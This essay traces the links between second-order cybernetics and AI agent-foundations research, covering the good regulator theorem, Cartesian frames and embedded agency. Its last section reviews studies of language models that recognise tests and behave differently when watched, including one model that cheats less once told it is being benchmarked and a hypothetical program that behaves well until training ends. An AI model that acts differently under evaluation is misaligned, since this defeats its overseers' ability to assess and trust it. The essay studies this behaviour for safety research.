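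Ashby's test for a list of variables addresses part of this problem. A list passes if the same state always leads to the same next state. Suppose the robot's planner treats its motor as part of the environment and records only the motor's speed setting. If the same command sometimes moves the robot 10 centimetres and sometimes 8, the list is too short, and the planner might add the motor's temperature. The test doesn't identify agents, since a pendulum described by its angle and velocity also passes. It also doesn't always select a single description, since Ashby's machine has five states for one observer and two for another. But it gives a reason to reject some frames, which Abel and colleagues don't provide.

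Ashby's table for the law of requisite variety also has the structure of a Cartesian frame. The regulator's replies are the agent's options, the disturbances are the possible environments, and each entry is an outcome. His example has nine disturbances and three replies. If the regulator sees the disturbance first, its options are instead all the ways to assign a reply to each disturbance, so the table has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 rows. The law implies that every row contains at least three different outcomes. In Garrabrant's terms, the regulator can't ensure that the outcome belongs to any set of fewer than three. Game theory is the likely common source. Ashby presented his law as a game, and Garrabrant names game theory as one of the sources of Cartesian frames, along with Judea Pearl's work on causality and what he calls "Hutter's Cybernetic Agent Model".

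Merging worlds in a Cartesian frame resembles the way Ashby's second observer merged five states into two, but Ashby required the coarser machine to stay predictable. A Cartesian frame has no successive states, and any merging of worlds gives another frame. Garrabrant added exact operations for moving the boundary between agent and environment, and theorems about what an agent can control and observe on each side of it. Ashby had also shown that an observer could redraw a system, but he had no comparable calculus of agents and subagents.

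In each case, someone other than the agent draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the robot's motor begins to slip, the engineer can move the motor from the agent to the environment by choosing a different table. To do this itself, the robot would first have to notice that the motor no longer does what the planner chooses. Neither Ashby's test nor a Cartesian frame describes how the robot should then redraw its own boundary while it continues to drive.

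## 1970 to 2026: what passed between the two traditions

Cartesian frames resemble Ashby's table for regulation, but that doesn't show that Garrabrant had read Ashby. Other influences are documented. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares wrote a paper about agents that are computed by the surrounding world, as Orseau and Ring had described, and used Orseau and Ring's phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" in the title. In the abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reprints, they credit Orseau and Ring with a model that fits the real world better than the traditional one, but warn that such an agent may fall into the procrastination paradox.

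### The reference lists

The early works on embedded agency contain no such acknowledgement of cybernetics. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* was the first general statement of the programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including Soares's report on world models. Demski and Garrabrant describe *Embedded Agency* as largely a reworking of the problems in that agenda. The table gives reference counts for these three works, using the 2020 version of *Embedded Agency*, and for two papers on reflective oracles.

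| Work | References | Older than 1970 | Works of cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, research agenda | 56 | 11 | 0 |
| Soares, world models | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Fallenstein and colleagues, reflective oracles | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Leike and colleagues, grain of truth | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* | 63 | 2 | 0 |

Von Foerster, Ashby, Wiener, Maturana and Varela appear in none of the five lists. The agenda does cite three people from the edges of cybernetics: Claude Shannon on chess, I. J. Good on ultraintelligent machines, and Anatol Rapoport on the prisoner's dilemma. Shannon had been a guest at McCulloch's conferences, Good belonged to the Ratio Club with Ashby and MacKay, and Rapoport helped to found a society for general systems research. But none of the three cited works is about including an observer.

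Searching for von Foerster by surname can turn up the wrong person. When Meulemans and colleagues cite "Foerster et al., 2018", they mean Jakob Foerster, who studies how several artificial agents learn together. In machine-learning papers, "Foerster" usually refers to him.

Meulemans and colleagues cite one work of cybernetics, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* by Conant and Ashby (1970). They mention it in a discussion of consciousness near the end of their paper, and their proofs don't depend on it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and Meulemans and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby when explaining how such a model helps the brain control its attention.

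The word "cybernetic" also appears in "Hutter's Cybernetic Agent Model", which Garrabrant named as a source of Cartesian frames. However, that model is dualistic, meaning that it treats the agent as separate from its environment. Agent foundations researchers therefore received, under the name of cybernetics, the view that work on embedded agency argues against.

### What a missing citation can show

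A missing citation is evidence that someone had not read a work only if a reader of that work would probably have cited it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a paper's writers had read von Foerster, and that those who had read him would cite him half the time. Of 100 such papers, 70 would not cite him because their writers hadn't read him, and 15 would not cite him even though their writers had. A missing citation would therefore lower the chance that the writers had read him from 30% to 18% (15/85). If readers would cite him only one time in ten, it would lower the chance only to 28% (27/97).

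In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant readily cite informal sources but few old ones. Of the paper's 63 references, 25 are posts on blogs, forums and personal websites. Only Löb's paper on his theorem and a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick are from before 1970. Demski and Garrabrant cite neither Gödel nor Kleene, although the paper uses Löb's theorem and programs that refer to each other's code. They surely knew of Gödel, so a missing citation does not show that they were unaware of a work.

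The absence of cybernetics from the agenda is a little more telling, because Soares and Fallenstein looked back as far as Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on a supposed chess-playing machine. They would probably have mentioned Ashby or von Foerster if they had thought of them as predecessors.

The five lists are not independent evidence, though, because Soares or Fallenstein wrote or co-wrote four of the five works, and Demski and Garrabrant worked at the same institute. One person's reading habits could explain several of the zeros.

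The history of AI is another reason to expect that people trained in it would not have come across von Foerster. The agenda cites the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later wrote that he had chosen it partly to avoid association with cybernetics, because he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The two subjects then developed separate journals and conferences. This separation makes it plausible that the founders of agent foundations didn't know second-order cybernetics, but it doesn't establish what any one of them had read. A conversation or a half-remembered popular book wouldn't appear in a reference list. Borrowing in the other direction wouldn't appear in these lists either, but in the writings of cyberneticians.

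A missing citation doesn't prove that there was no connection, as Conant and Ashby's own paper shows. None of its six references is to von Foerster, but Ashby gave his address as the laboratory that von Foerster had founded at Urbana, and Conant worked at the same university's Chicago campus.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on the other two, so that Z = ψ(R, S). Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

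H(Z) = −Σ(z) p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

The entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators is a function from S to R, so it always takes the same action in a given state.

Suppose that the weather is cold half the time, mild a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time. A regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing, with these results:

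| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| Mild | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| Hot | 30° | 25° | 20° |

A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20°, so the entropy is 0. If it tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to heat, the room is at 20° seven eighths of the time and at 25° one eighth of the time, and the entropy rises to 0.54 bits. The proof generalizes this:

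1. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Shift some probability to the action whose outcome is more common overall. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy. The regulator was therefore not one of the best.
3. One of the best regulators can randomize only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Randomizing gains nothing there, so the simplest regulator always takes the same action.

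Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They concluded that it was no longer an open question whether the brain models its environment, because "it must".

The proof doesn't support this. Suppose the room's insulation keeps it at 20° in any weather if the regulator does nothing. The rule "always do nothing" is then a function of the weather and satisfies the theorem, but it contains no information about the weather. The proof also gives the regulator the true state of the system, so the regulator never has to infer that state from evidence, as the robot does when it builds a map from laser readings. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a regulator that always kept the room at 40° would achieve an entropy of 0 too.

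A commenter on a later post about the theorem objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything. Followers of perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive, have made similar arguments on LessWrong since 2009. Conant and Ashby had considered regulators like this, which react to an error after it occurs. Their example was a cow, whose brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools. But when icy air blows on the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby thought it better to react to the cause, here the cold air, because a regulator that reacts only to errors can never keep the outcome perfectly constant.

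They held that the theorem covers both types, though in a weaker sense for those that react to errors. But the theorem applies only to the best possible regulators. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19° and off at 21° is good enough for most people, and the theorem implies nothing about what such a device must contain.

The regulator is also not part of S. Conant and Ashby asked how a regulator's actions must depend on a system outside it, so their theorem belongs to first-order cybernetics, and their regulator is a dualistic agent. Meulemans and colleagues cite the theorem for an agent that controls its own attention, which is harder to fit into this scheme. If S is the state of attention before a correction and Z is the state after it, each correction affects the next S, whereas the proof takes the probabilities of S as given.

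### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He looked for conditions under which a regulator really must contain a model.

He first gave the regulator some data X instead of the true state S, and replaced low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. The best action then depends only on how probable each state is given the data. If two readings of X imply the same probabilities, the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action for both. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a model, but it concerns only behaviour. A regulator could do equally well with a fixed list that pairs each reading with an action, without calculating any probabilities.

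Wentworth therefore divided the regulator's work into two rounds. In the first, the regulator observes X and stores a record M. In the second, it learns which task it faces, Y, and must act using only M and Y. Storage uses resources, so M should contain as little information as possible without making the regulator's decisions worse.

Suppose the robot takes a sensor reading in the morning and learns in the evening which of two errands to run. A corridor on its route adds ten minutes if it is blocked and none if it is clear. The robot can instead take a detour, which adds five minutes on the first errand and eight on the second.

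| Reading | Chance of a blocked corridor | Expected delay in the corridor | Best route, first errand | Best route, second errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 2 minutes | corridor | corridor |
| b | 0.2 | 2 minutes | corridor | corridor |
| c | 0.6 | 6 minutes | detour | corridor |
| d | 0.9 | 9 minutes | detour | detour |

If the robot only had to run the first errand, it could store a single bit to distinguish "a or b" from "c or d". Because it may have to run the second errand, it also needs to distinguish c from d, but it never needs to distinguish a from b. The smallest sufficient record has three possible values, one for each probability in the table, so it encodes exactly what the robot should believe about the corridor.

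Wentworth proved that this happens whenever the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two readings implying different probabilities, the best actions differ on at least one task. The record M then matches the probabilities one to one, however the regulator encodes them.

This result describes what is inside the regulator, which the original theorem did not. One reader concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. That goes further than the proof, which assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible record. A network that makes fairly good decisions and has memory to spare meets neither assumption.

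By December 2025, more than forty forum posts and comments had linked to Wentworth's post. Some are part of a search for "selection theorems", results about what an agent must be like if some process has selected it for doing well. This is the best-documented contact between cybernetics and agent foundations, but it came too late to explain the origin of embedded agency, because Demski and Garrabrant had published their posts in 2018.

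### The link that did not appear

Wentworth wasn't sure whether his result for partial data also holds when the goal is low entropy, as in the original theorem. He described that version as "more like an embedded agency problem", because what the regulator does after one reading can change what it should do after another. For example, suppose there are two equally likely readings. After the first, the regulator can bring the room to 18° or 20°, and after the second, to 20° or 22°. Each choice fixes the temperature exactly, so if we consider each reading separately, both choices give an entropy of 0. But choosing 20° after both readings gives an overall entropy of 0, while choosing 18° after the first and 22° after the second gives 1 bit.

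Alice's card game has a similar structure, because her policy for low cards affects Bob's estimate when her card is high.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) solves the version with low entropy. The regulator may have only partial information, and chance may affect both the system and the outcome. Suppose that after a certain reading the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Let P<sub>1</sub> be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action after that reading, and P<sub>2</sub> the distribution if it always took the second. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts:

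H(qP<sub>1</sub> + (1 − q)P<sub>2</sub>) ≥ qH(P<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − q)H(P<sub>2</sub>)

At least one of the two fixed choices is therefore as good as the mixture, and it is strictly better unless P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the same. By a similar argument, a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no unnecessary complexity takes the same action after any two readings that imply the same probabilities for the state of the system. The post stresses that this result concerns the regulator's behaviour and leaves its internal structure open.

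In the comments on the post, its author said that Wentworth's remark had prompted the work, but that the problem turned out not to lead to embedded agency, though "it would have been cool if it did".

The temperature example suggests why. The choices after the two readings depend on each other, but an engineer can deal with this by comparing complete rules from outside before the regulator starts. The regulator doesn't have to predict itself, and nothing in its surroundings predicts it. Alice's problem is harder because Bob understands her reasoning and reacts to it.

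### Common ancestors

Both traditions could have learned about self-reference from the same logicians, whom both cite explicitly. Fallenstein and colleagues appeal twice to Kleene's recursion theorem, citing a 1967 textbook, to show that two programs can access each other's code and that the circular definitions of their agents are harmless. Soares and Fallenstein cite Gödel's 1934 lectures on undecidable propositions. Among the cyberneticians, von Foerster discussed Gödel, Löfgren used Kleene's theorem to explain how cells reproduce, and Varela acknowledged that his truth tables were the same as Kleene's.

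Kleene published both the recursion theorem and his three-valued truth tables in one short paper, *On Notation for Ordinal Numbers* (1938). Varela's calculus has the same tables, and reflective oracles rely on the theorem. The two traditions could therefore have arrived at similar treatments of self-reference without any contact.

The alignment researchers point to philosophy for the premise that the observer or agent is part of the world. Logic doesn't account for this premise. Orseau and Ring liken the traditional separation of agent and environment to dualism in the philosophy of mind, and their own approach to physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Demski and Garrabrant cite Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Philosophers were asking whether the mind is separate from the physical world centuries before cybernetics, so researchers in either tradition could have taken up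 the question without the other.

Another possible ancestor is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) popularized self-reference. Meulemans and colleagues cite his 1983 work on cooperation between similar agents. They also compare their agent, whose predictive model has to predict an agent that uses that same model, to what Hofstadter called a strange loop. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* appeared five years after von Foerster distinguished observed from observing systems and four years after Varela published his calculus, so it can't be a source of either, but it may well have influenced the later tradition. Hofstadter coined the verb "to quine" in that book, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and both Fallenstein and colleagues and Demski and Garrabrant use "quining" for the way their programs refer to each other. However, programmers have used the word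 for decades, so they could have learned it without reading the book.

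## Who is included, and for what purpose

Cyberneticians and alignment researchers drew on the same logicians for different purposes. Von Foerster wanted people who describe something to include themselves in the description and take responsibility for it. In the case of an engineer and her robot, he was mainly concerned with the engineer. Demski and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with the robot. Like other researchers in agent foundations, they want to know how to design an agent that can reason about a world it is part of.

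### Choosing one's own purpose

Von Foerster turned from logic to ethics only in the last few sentences of his 1979 talk, just after taking up Pask's distinction between an observer who states a system's purpose and one who states his own. An engineer states a robot's purpose when he says it is meant to map the room, and his own when he says he is building it to pay his rent. Von Foerster argued that a cybernetics of society has to let observers state their own purposes, because this makes them autonomous. Otherwise, he warned, somebody else will choose a purpose for them, and people will have an excuse to say they were only obeying orders.

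Including observers in a description does not establish that they are responsible for what they describe. An engineer can fully describe her part in building a robot and still blame her employer for the result. She can also leave herself out of her report and take responsibility for everything the robot does. To get from description to responsibility, von Foerster needed the further premise that observers are free to choose.

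Von Foerster argued for this premise in 1991. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is decidable, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. He considered the question of how the universe began undecidable in principle, because nobody witnessed it. He then proposed that "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." He meant that rules already determine the answers to decidable questions, so people can choose their answers only to undecidable ones. Because nothing forces that choice, they are responsible for it.

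One of Heinz von Foerster's undecidable questions is whether a person is apart from the universe or part of it. He thought that people who consider themselves apart from it feel entitled to tell others "Thou shalt", which he called the origin of moral codes. People who consider themselves part of it can tell only themselves what to do, which he called the origin of ethics.

Demski and Garrabrant do not treat this question as a matter of choice. A hot afternoon slows the robot's processor whatever the robot or the engineer decides to believe. Von Foerster's question seems to combine a factual question with a practical one. He described one answer as being a citizen of an independent universe whose rules we may discover, and the other as taking part in a conspiracy whose rules we are inventing. People invent customs, but not the effect of heat on a processor. Demski and Garrabrant hold a third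 view, that an agent is part of the universe but still has to discover most of its rules.

### The theorist outside the problem

Demski and Garrabrant discuss their own standpoint in a subsection of *Embedded Agency* called "Viewing the problem from outside". It follows the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes 5 dollars because it has proved a misleading sentence about what would happen if it took 10. They note that people can easily write down the correct answer to such a problem, and suggest that this is because people really are outside it. A theorist describes the problem and then supplies an agent. If that agent does badly, she can try another in the same problem, so for her the payoff is a function of the agent, but the agent cannot swap itself for another and compare the results.

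"Embedded Agency" allows that there may be no correct account of what would happen if an agent acted differently. But it argues that calling such accounts subjective, or invented by the agent, doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something in the real world to make decisions. A person choosing between 5 and 10 dollars who knows she will take the 10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the 5. This thought is absurd but harmless, since she still takes the 10. An agent that is about to take the 5 may have an equally absurd belief about the 10 that keeps it from seeing its mistake.

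A later subsection cites Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* for a similar worry, that an agent's hypotheses may also describe the world from outside.

Von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems. Demski and Garrabrant's subject is second-order, since an embedded agent observes its world and itself, but their standpoint is mostly first-order. They describe the five-and-ten agent from outside and state its purpose, which is to get as much money as possible. The standpoint matters more to von Foerster, because he demanded that observers account for their own accounting.

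By Pask's test, *Embedded Agency* contains a second-order statement. In their conclusion, Demski and Garrabrant explain that they treated the problems as an intellectual puzzle, though curiosity is not their ultimate reason for working on them. They think that researchers who look only for practical results are more tempted to rely on shaky premises. This describes their own purposes, but the mathematics, including the result that the five-and-ten agent would take the 5 dollars, does not depend on those purposes.

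The best reply to the charge is that a theory of embedded agents also applies to the theorist, because the theorist is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents lack "the luxury of stepping outside of the universe", and researchers lack it too. The theory also includes people as agents, since in one version of the robust delegation problem a human builds a more capable successor.

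A theory of gravity applies to the physicist who wrote it, but it doesn't explain how she came to write it. A complete theory of embedded agency might, because writing a theory requires someone much smaller than the world to reason and make choices. The existing results cover only part of this. The engineer's memory, like the robot's, has too few states to record every possible state of the room. Theorems about agents with reflective oracles don't apply to her, because she doesn't have one, and none of the theory explains why she gave the robot one goal and not another. The reply therefore describes the researchers' aim well, but they have not yet produced a theory that explains how it came to be written.

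### Theorems and changed practices

Successful work in agent foundations usually produces a theorem, an algorithm or a precisely stated open problem that other people can check. For example, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues could check the 2016 work on the grain of truth problem and improve on it.

Second-order cyberneticians more often want to change how people inquire. In *Living in cybernetics*, Glanville (2015) wanted to establish cybernetics as "a way of acting" as well as a way of thinking. He was following the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who asked the American Society for Cybernetics in 1968 to apply cybernetics to itself. A society can do this without proving anything, by changing how it holds its conferences.

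Von Foerster's comparison with the eye's blind spot helps explain this standard. We don't see a black patch where the eye has no receptors, so we don't notice that anything is missing. He held that only a "second-order" therapy can help people who do not see that they do not see. A theorem may be of little use to them, because someone first has to suspect there is something to prove. Demski and Garrabrant use similar language when they recommend curiosity as a way to attend to blind spots and recheck assumptions.

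But a practice can change without improving. If the engineer begins to publish every adjustment she made before her robot behaved as she wanted, other engineers can try to repeat her work. If they succeed more often than before, that would be evidence for the new practice. An appeal to be more reflective is much harder to evaluate unless somebody specifies what should improve.

In *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, the architect Dietmar Koering (2023) criticizes work on AI from the perspective of second-order cybernetics, arguing that people should examine the ethics of developing, deploying and using AI systems as well as the ethics of what the systems do. By this standard, a proof that a robot will pursue its goal is incomplete because it leaves out who chose the goal and why. Koering also reports the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's objection that uncritically attributing intelligence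 and learning to algorithms degrades human and social intelligence.

The first complaint is fair if the researchers present their proof as a full account of safety. It doesn't count against the proof itself, because even an engineer who has chosen the robot's goal responsibly needs to know whether the robot will pursue it. Krippendorff's objection is weaker against the mathematics, where an agent may be only a function from histories to actions, than against people who apply the results to a product and forget how little "agent" meant in the definition.

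Von Foerster's ethics has drawn the opposite complaint, that it is too imprecise. He advised people to "act always so as to increase the number of choices". According to Koering, the cybernetician Mick Ashby objected that this rule doesn't specify when to stop. Koering disagrees, citing Paul Pangaro's recollection that von Foerster wanted a thoughtful set of viable alternatives, not a large number of arbitrary ones. This reading makes the advice more sensible for a person, but someone programming a robot would still have to define "viable" and decide how much time the robot should spend comparing alternatives.

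Demski and Garrabrant do not discuss von Foerster, but they would probably make a similar complaint. They want to know how an agent can invent a good account of what would happen if it acted differently, not just that it invents one.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) revisit Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The theorem therefore involves both the observer's description of the regulator, like an engineer's of a robot, and the regulator's description of its environment, like the robot's of a room.

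In their setting, time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The agent has a set of possible states X, and its current state x determines its action. The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state and sending the agent a sensor reading. The reading and the agent's old state then determine its new state.

An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) she considers satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

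One example is a thermostat that is either on or off. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. At the end of each step, the sensor reads "cold" at 19° or below, "neutral" at 20° and "warm" at 21° or above. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a warm reading turns it off, and a neutral reading leaves it as it is.

Suppose the observer considers 19° to 21° satisfactory. If the thermostat starts on at 19°, the temperature goes to 20°, 21°, 20°, 19° and so on. The regulating set consists of four pairs: (on, 19°), (on, 20°), (off, 21°) and (off, 20°). Virgo and colleagues use such a set to define the belief ψ that the observer attributes to the agent in each state:

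ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°. When it is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20° or 21°. The observer may interpret it this way only if the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would:

1. The thermostat is on and believes that the room is at 19° or 20°.
2. The room warms by one degree, so the temperature must now be 20° or 21°.
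3. If the reading is "warm", only 21° is possible. The thermostat turns off, and its new belief, "20° or 21°", includes 21°.
4. If the reading is "neutral", only 20° is possible. The thermostat stays on, and its belief, "19° or 20°", includes 20°.

The agent may forget something it could have inferred, as the thermostat does here, but it must not rule out a temperature that is still possible.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator with the sets G and R exactly when the attributed beliefs update consistently, at least one of them allows some state of the environment, and each belief implies that the goal is met. The proof is short because R and the beliefs contain the same information. R lists it as pairs, and ψ groups the pairs by the agent's state.

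An observer can attribute a model to a thermostat, even though the thermostat contains only a switch and a sensor. This answers the objection that a thermostat regulates a room without a model, but only in a modest sense. The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the attributed beliefs are still about the animal's environment.

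The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. This belief is true but never changes, and they think there may be no good reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and most agents are somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

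Virgo and colleagues emphasize that the observer has to choose what to treat as the agent, what goal to attribute to it and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. A second observer who considers 18° to 22° satisfactory and uses the largest regulating set available to her can attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat.

| Thermostat | Belief if 19° to 21° is satisfactory | Belief if 18° to 22° is satisfactory |
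|---|---|---|
| On | 19° or 20° | 18°, 19°, 20° or 21° |
| Off | 20° or 21° | 19°, 20°, 21° or 22° |

Both interpretations are correct, but an observer cannot attribute just any beliefs to the thermostat. She cannot claim, for example, that it believes the room is at exactly 19° whenever it is on. Heating the room from 19° brings it to 20° and gives a neutral reading, so the thermostat stays on and would still believe the room is at 19°, which its own evidence contradicts. Abel and colleagues had argued that agency depends on a frame of reference but had not explained how to select one. Requiring consistency excludes some interpretations but leaves many.

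The result partly meets von Foerster's demand, because Virgo and colleagues acknowledge the observer's choices. But their equations describe only the agent and its environment, not the observer. One could apply the theorem again to the observer's beliefs and purposes, but someone would then have to choose a good set for her.

Virgo and colleagues also consider ways to remove the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and interpretation at once, or rank them by some numerical measure. One could also follow the theory of autopoiesis and treat a system's survival as its goal, so that the good set contains all the states in which the system still exists. This comes closest to letting a system have a purpose of its own, but someone would still have to decide what counts as existing, for instance after an engineer has replaced half of the thermostat's parts.

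A designer can use the theorem to describe an agent that already works, but not to learn how to build one. The thermostat cannot use the beliefs that an observer attributes to it.

### A language model that recognizes a test

Developers test language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, partly to find out how they will behave in ordinary use. The results may be misleading if a model recognizes the test. Demski and Garrabrant worried in the same way about a program that behaves well only while its trainers are testing it. The trainers could repeatedly simulate the end of training so that the program cannot easily recognize the real end. But training mainly ensures good average performance, and the program could fail just once, when failing would do the most damage.

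A tester has to find out what the model represents about its situation and how much the test changes its behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the first of these in six models. They took 16 pairs of similar prompts from an earlier study, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator, and measured the average difference in the model's internal activity. They used this difference to score prompts from a test of honesty and from real conversations. Given one prompt of each type, the score identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

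The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model, acting as judge, found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score barely predicted which answers would contain a sign. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity towards "evaluator", several models gave more signs of awareness. A tester who reads only the answers can therefore miss a distinction that the model represents internally.

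This is still weak evidence that a model represents itself. The score separates test prompts from conversations, so it shows that the model represents something about the prompt. To represent itself as the subject of a test, the model would also need to represent that its own answers are being scored. Similarly, a robot can recognize the engineer's laboratory without locating itself on its map.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) measured the effect on behaviour more directly by giving models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

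| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

For the newer model, the tester's sentence cut the measured rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. Either figure may differ from the rate in ordinary use, because a model may suspect a test even without the sentence.

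A test can affect a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't suspect it is being tested. When the engineer moves a chair, the robot swerves, although it has no representation of being observed. A model can also recognize a test and behave much as usual. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

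A researcher can find out whether the representation causes the change by altering the representation and keeping the test the same. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in code, only when it was being tested. When they then suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it wrote code during tests as it would in ordinary use. The experiment demonstrates the method, but it doesn't show how often other models behave differently in tests, because this model was trained to.

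Anthropic's score for Claude Mythos 5.2 counts transcripts in which the model both treats the situation as a test and lets this "shape a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was 43% on one set of tests, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The direction matters because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it expects no real consequences. The tests behind the 43% score could therefore make the model look either safer or less safe than it is.

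Some testers have begun to treat their own influence as part of the result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The evaluator could decide this from a record of the model's output and a willingness to doubt its own test, without a theory of embedded agency. Von Foerster would have wanted the evaluator to state its purpose as well, since people who want to release a model may choose different tests from people looking for its faults.
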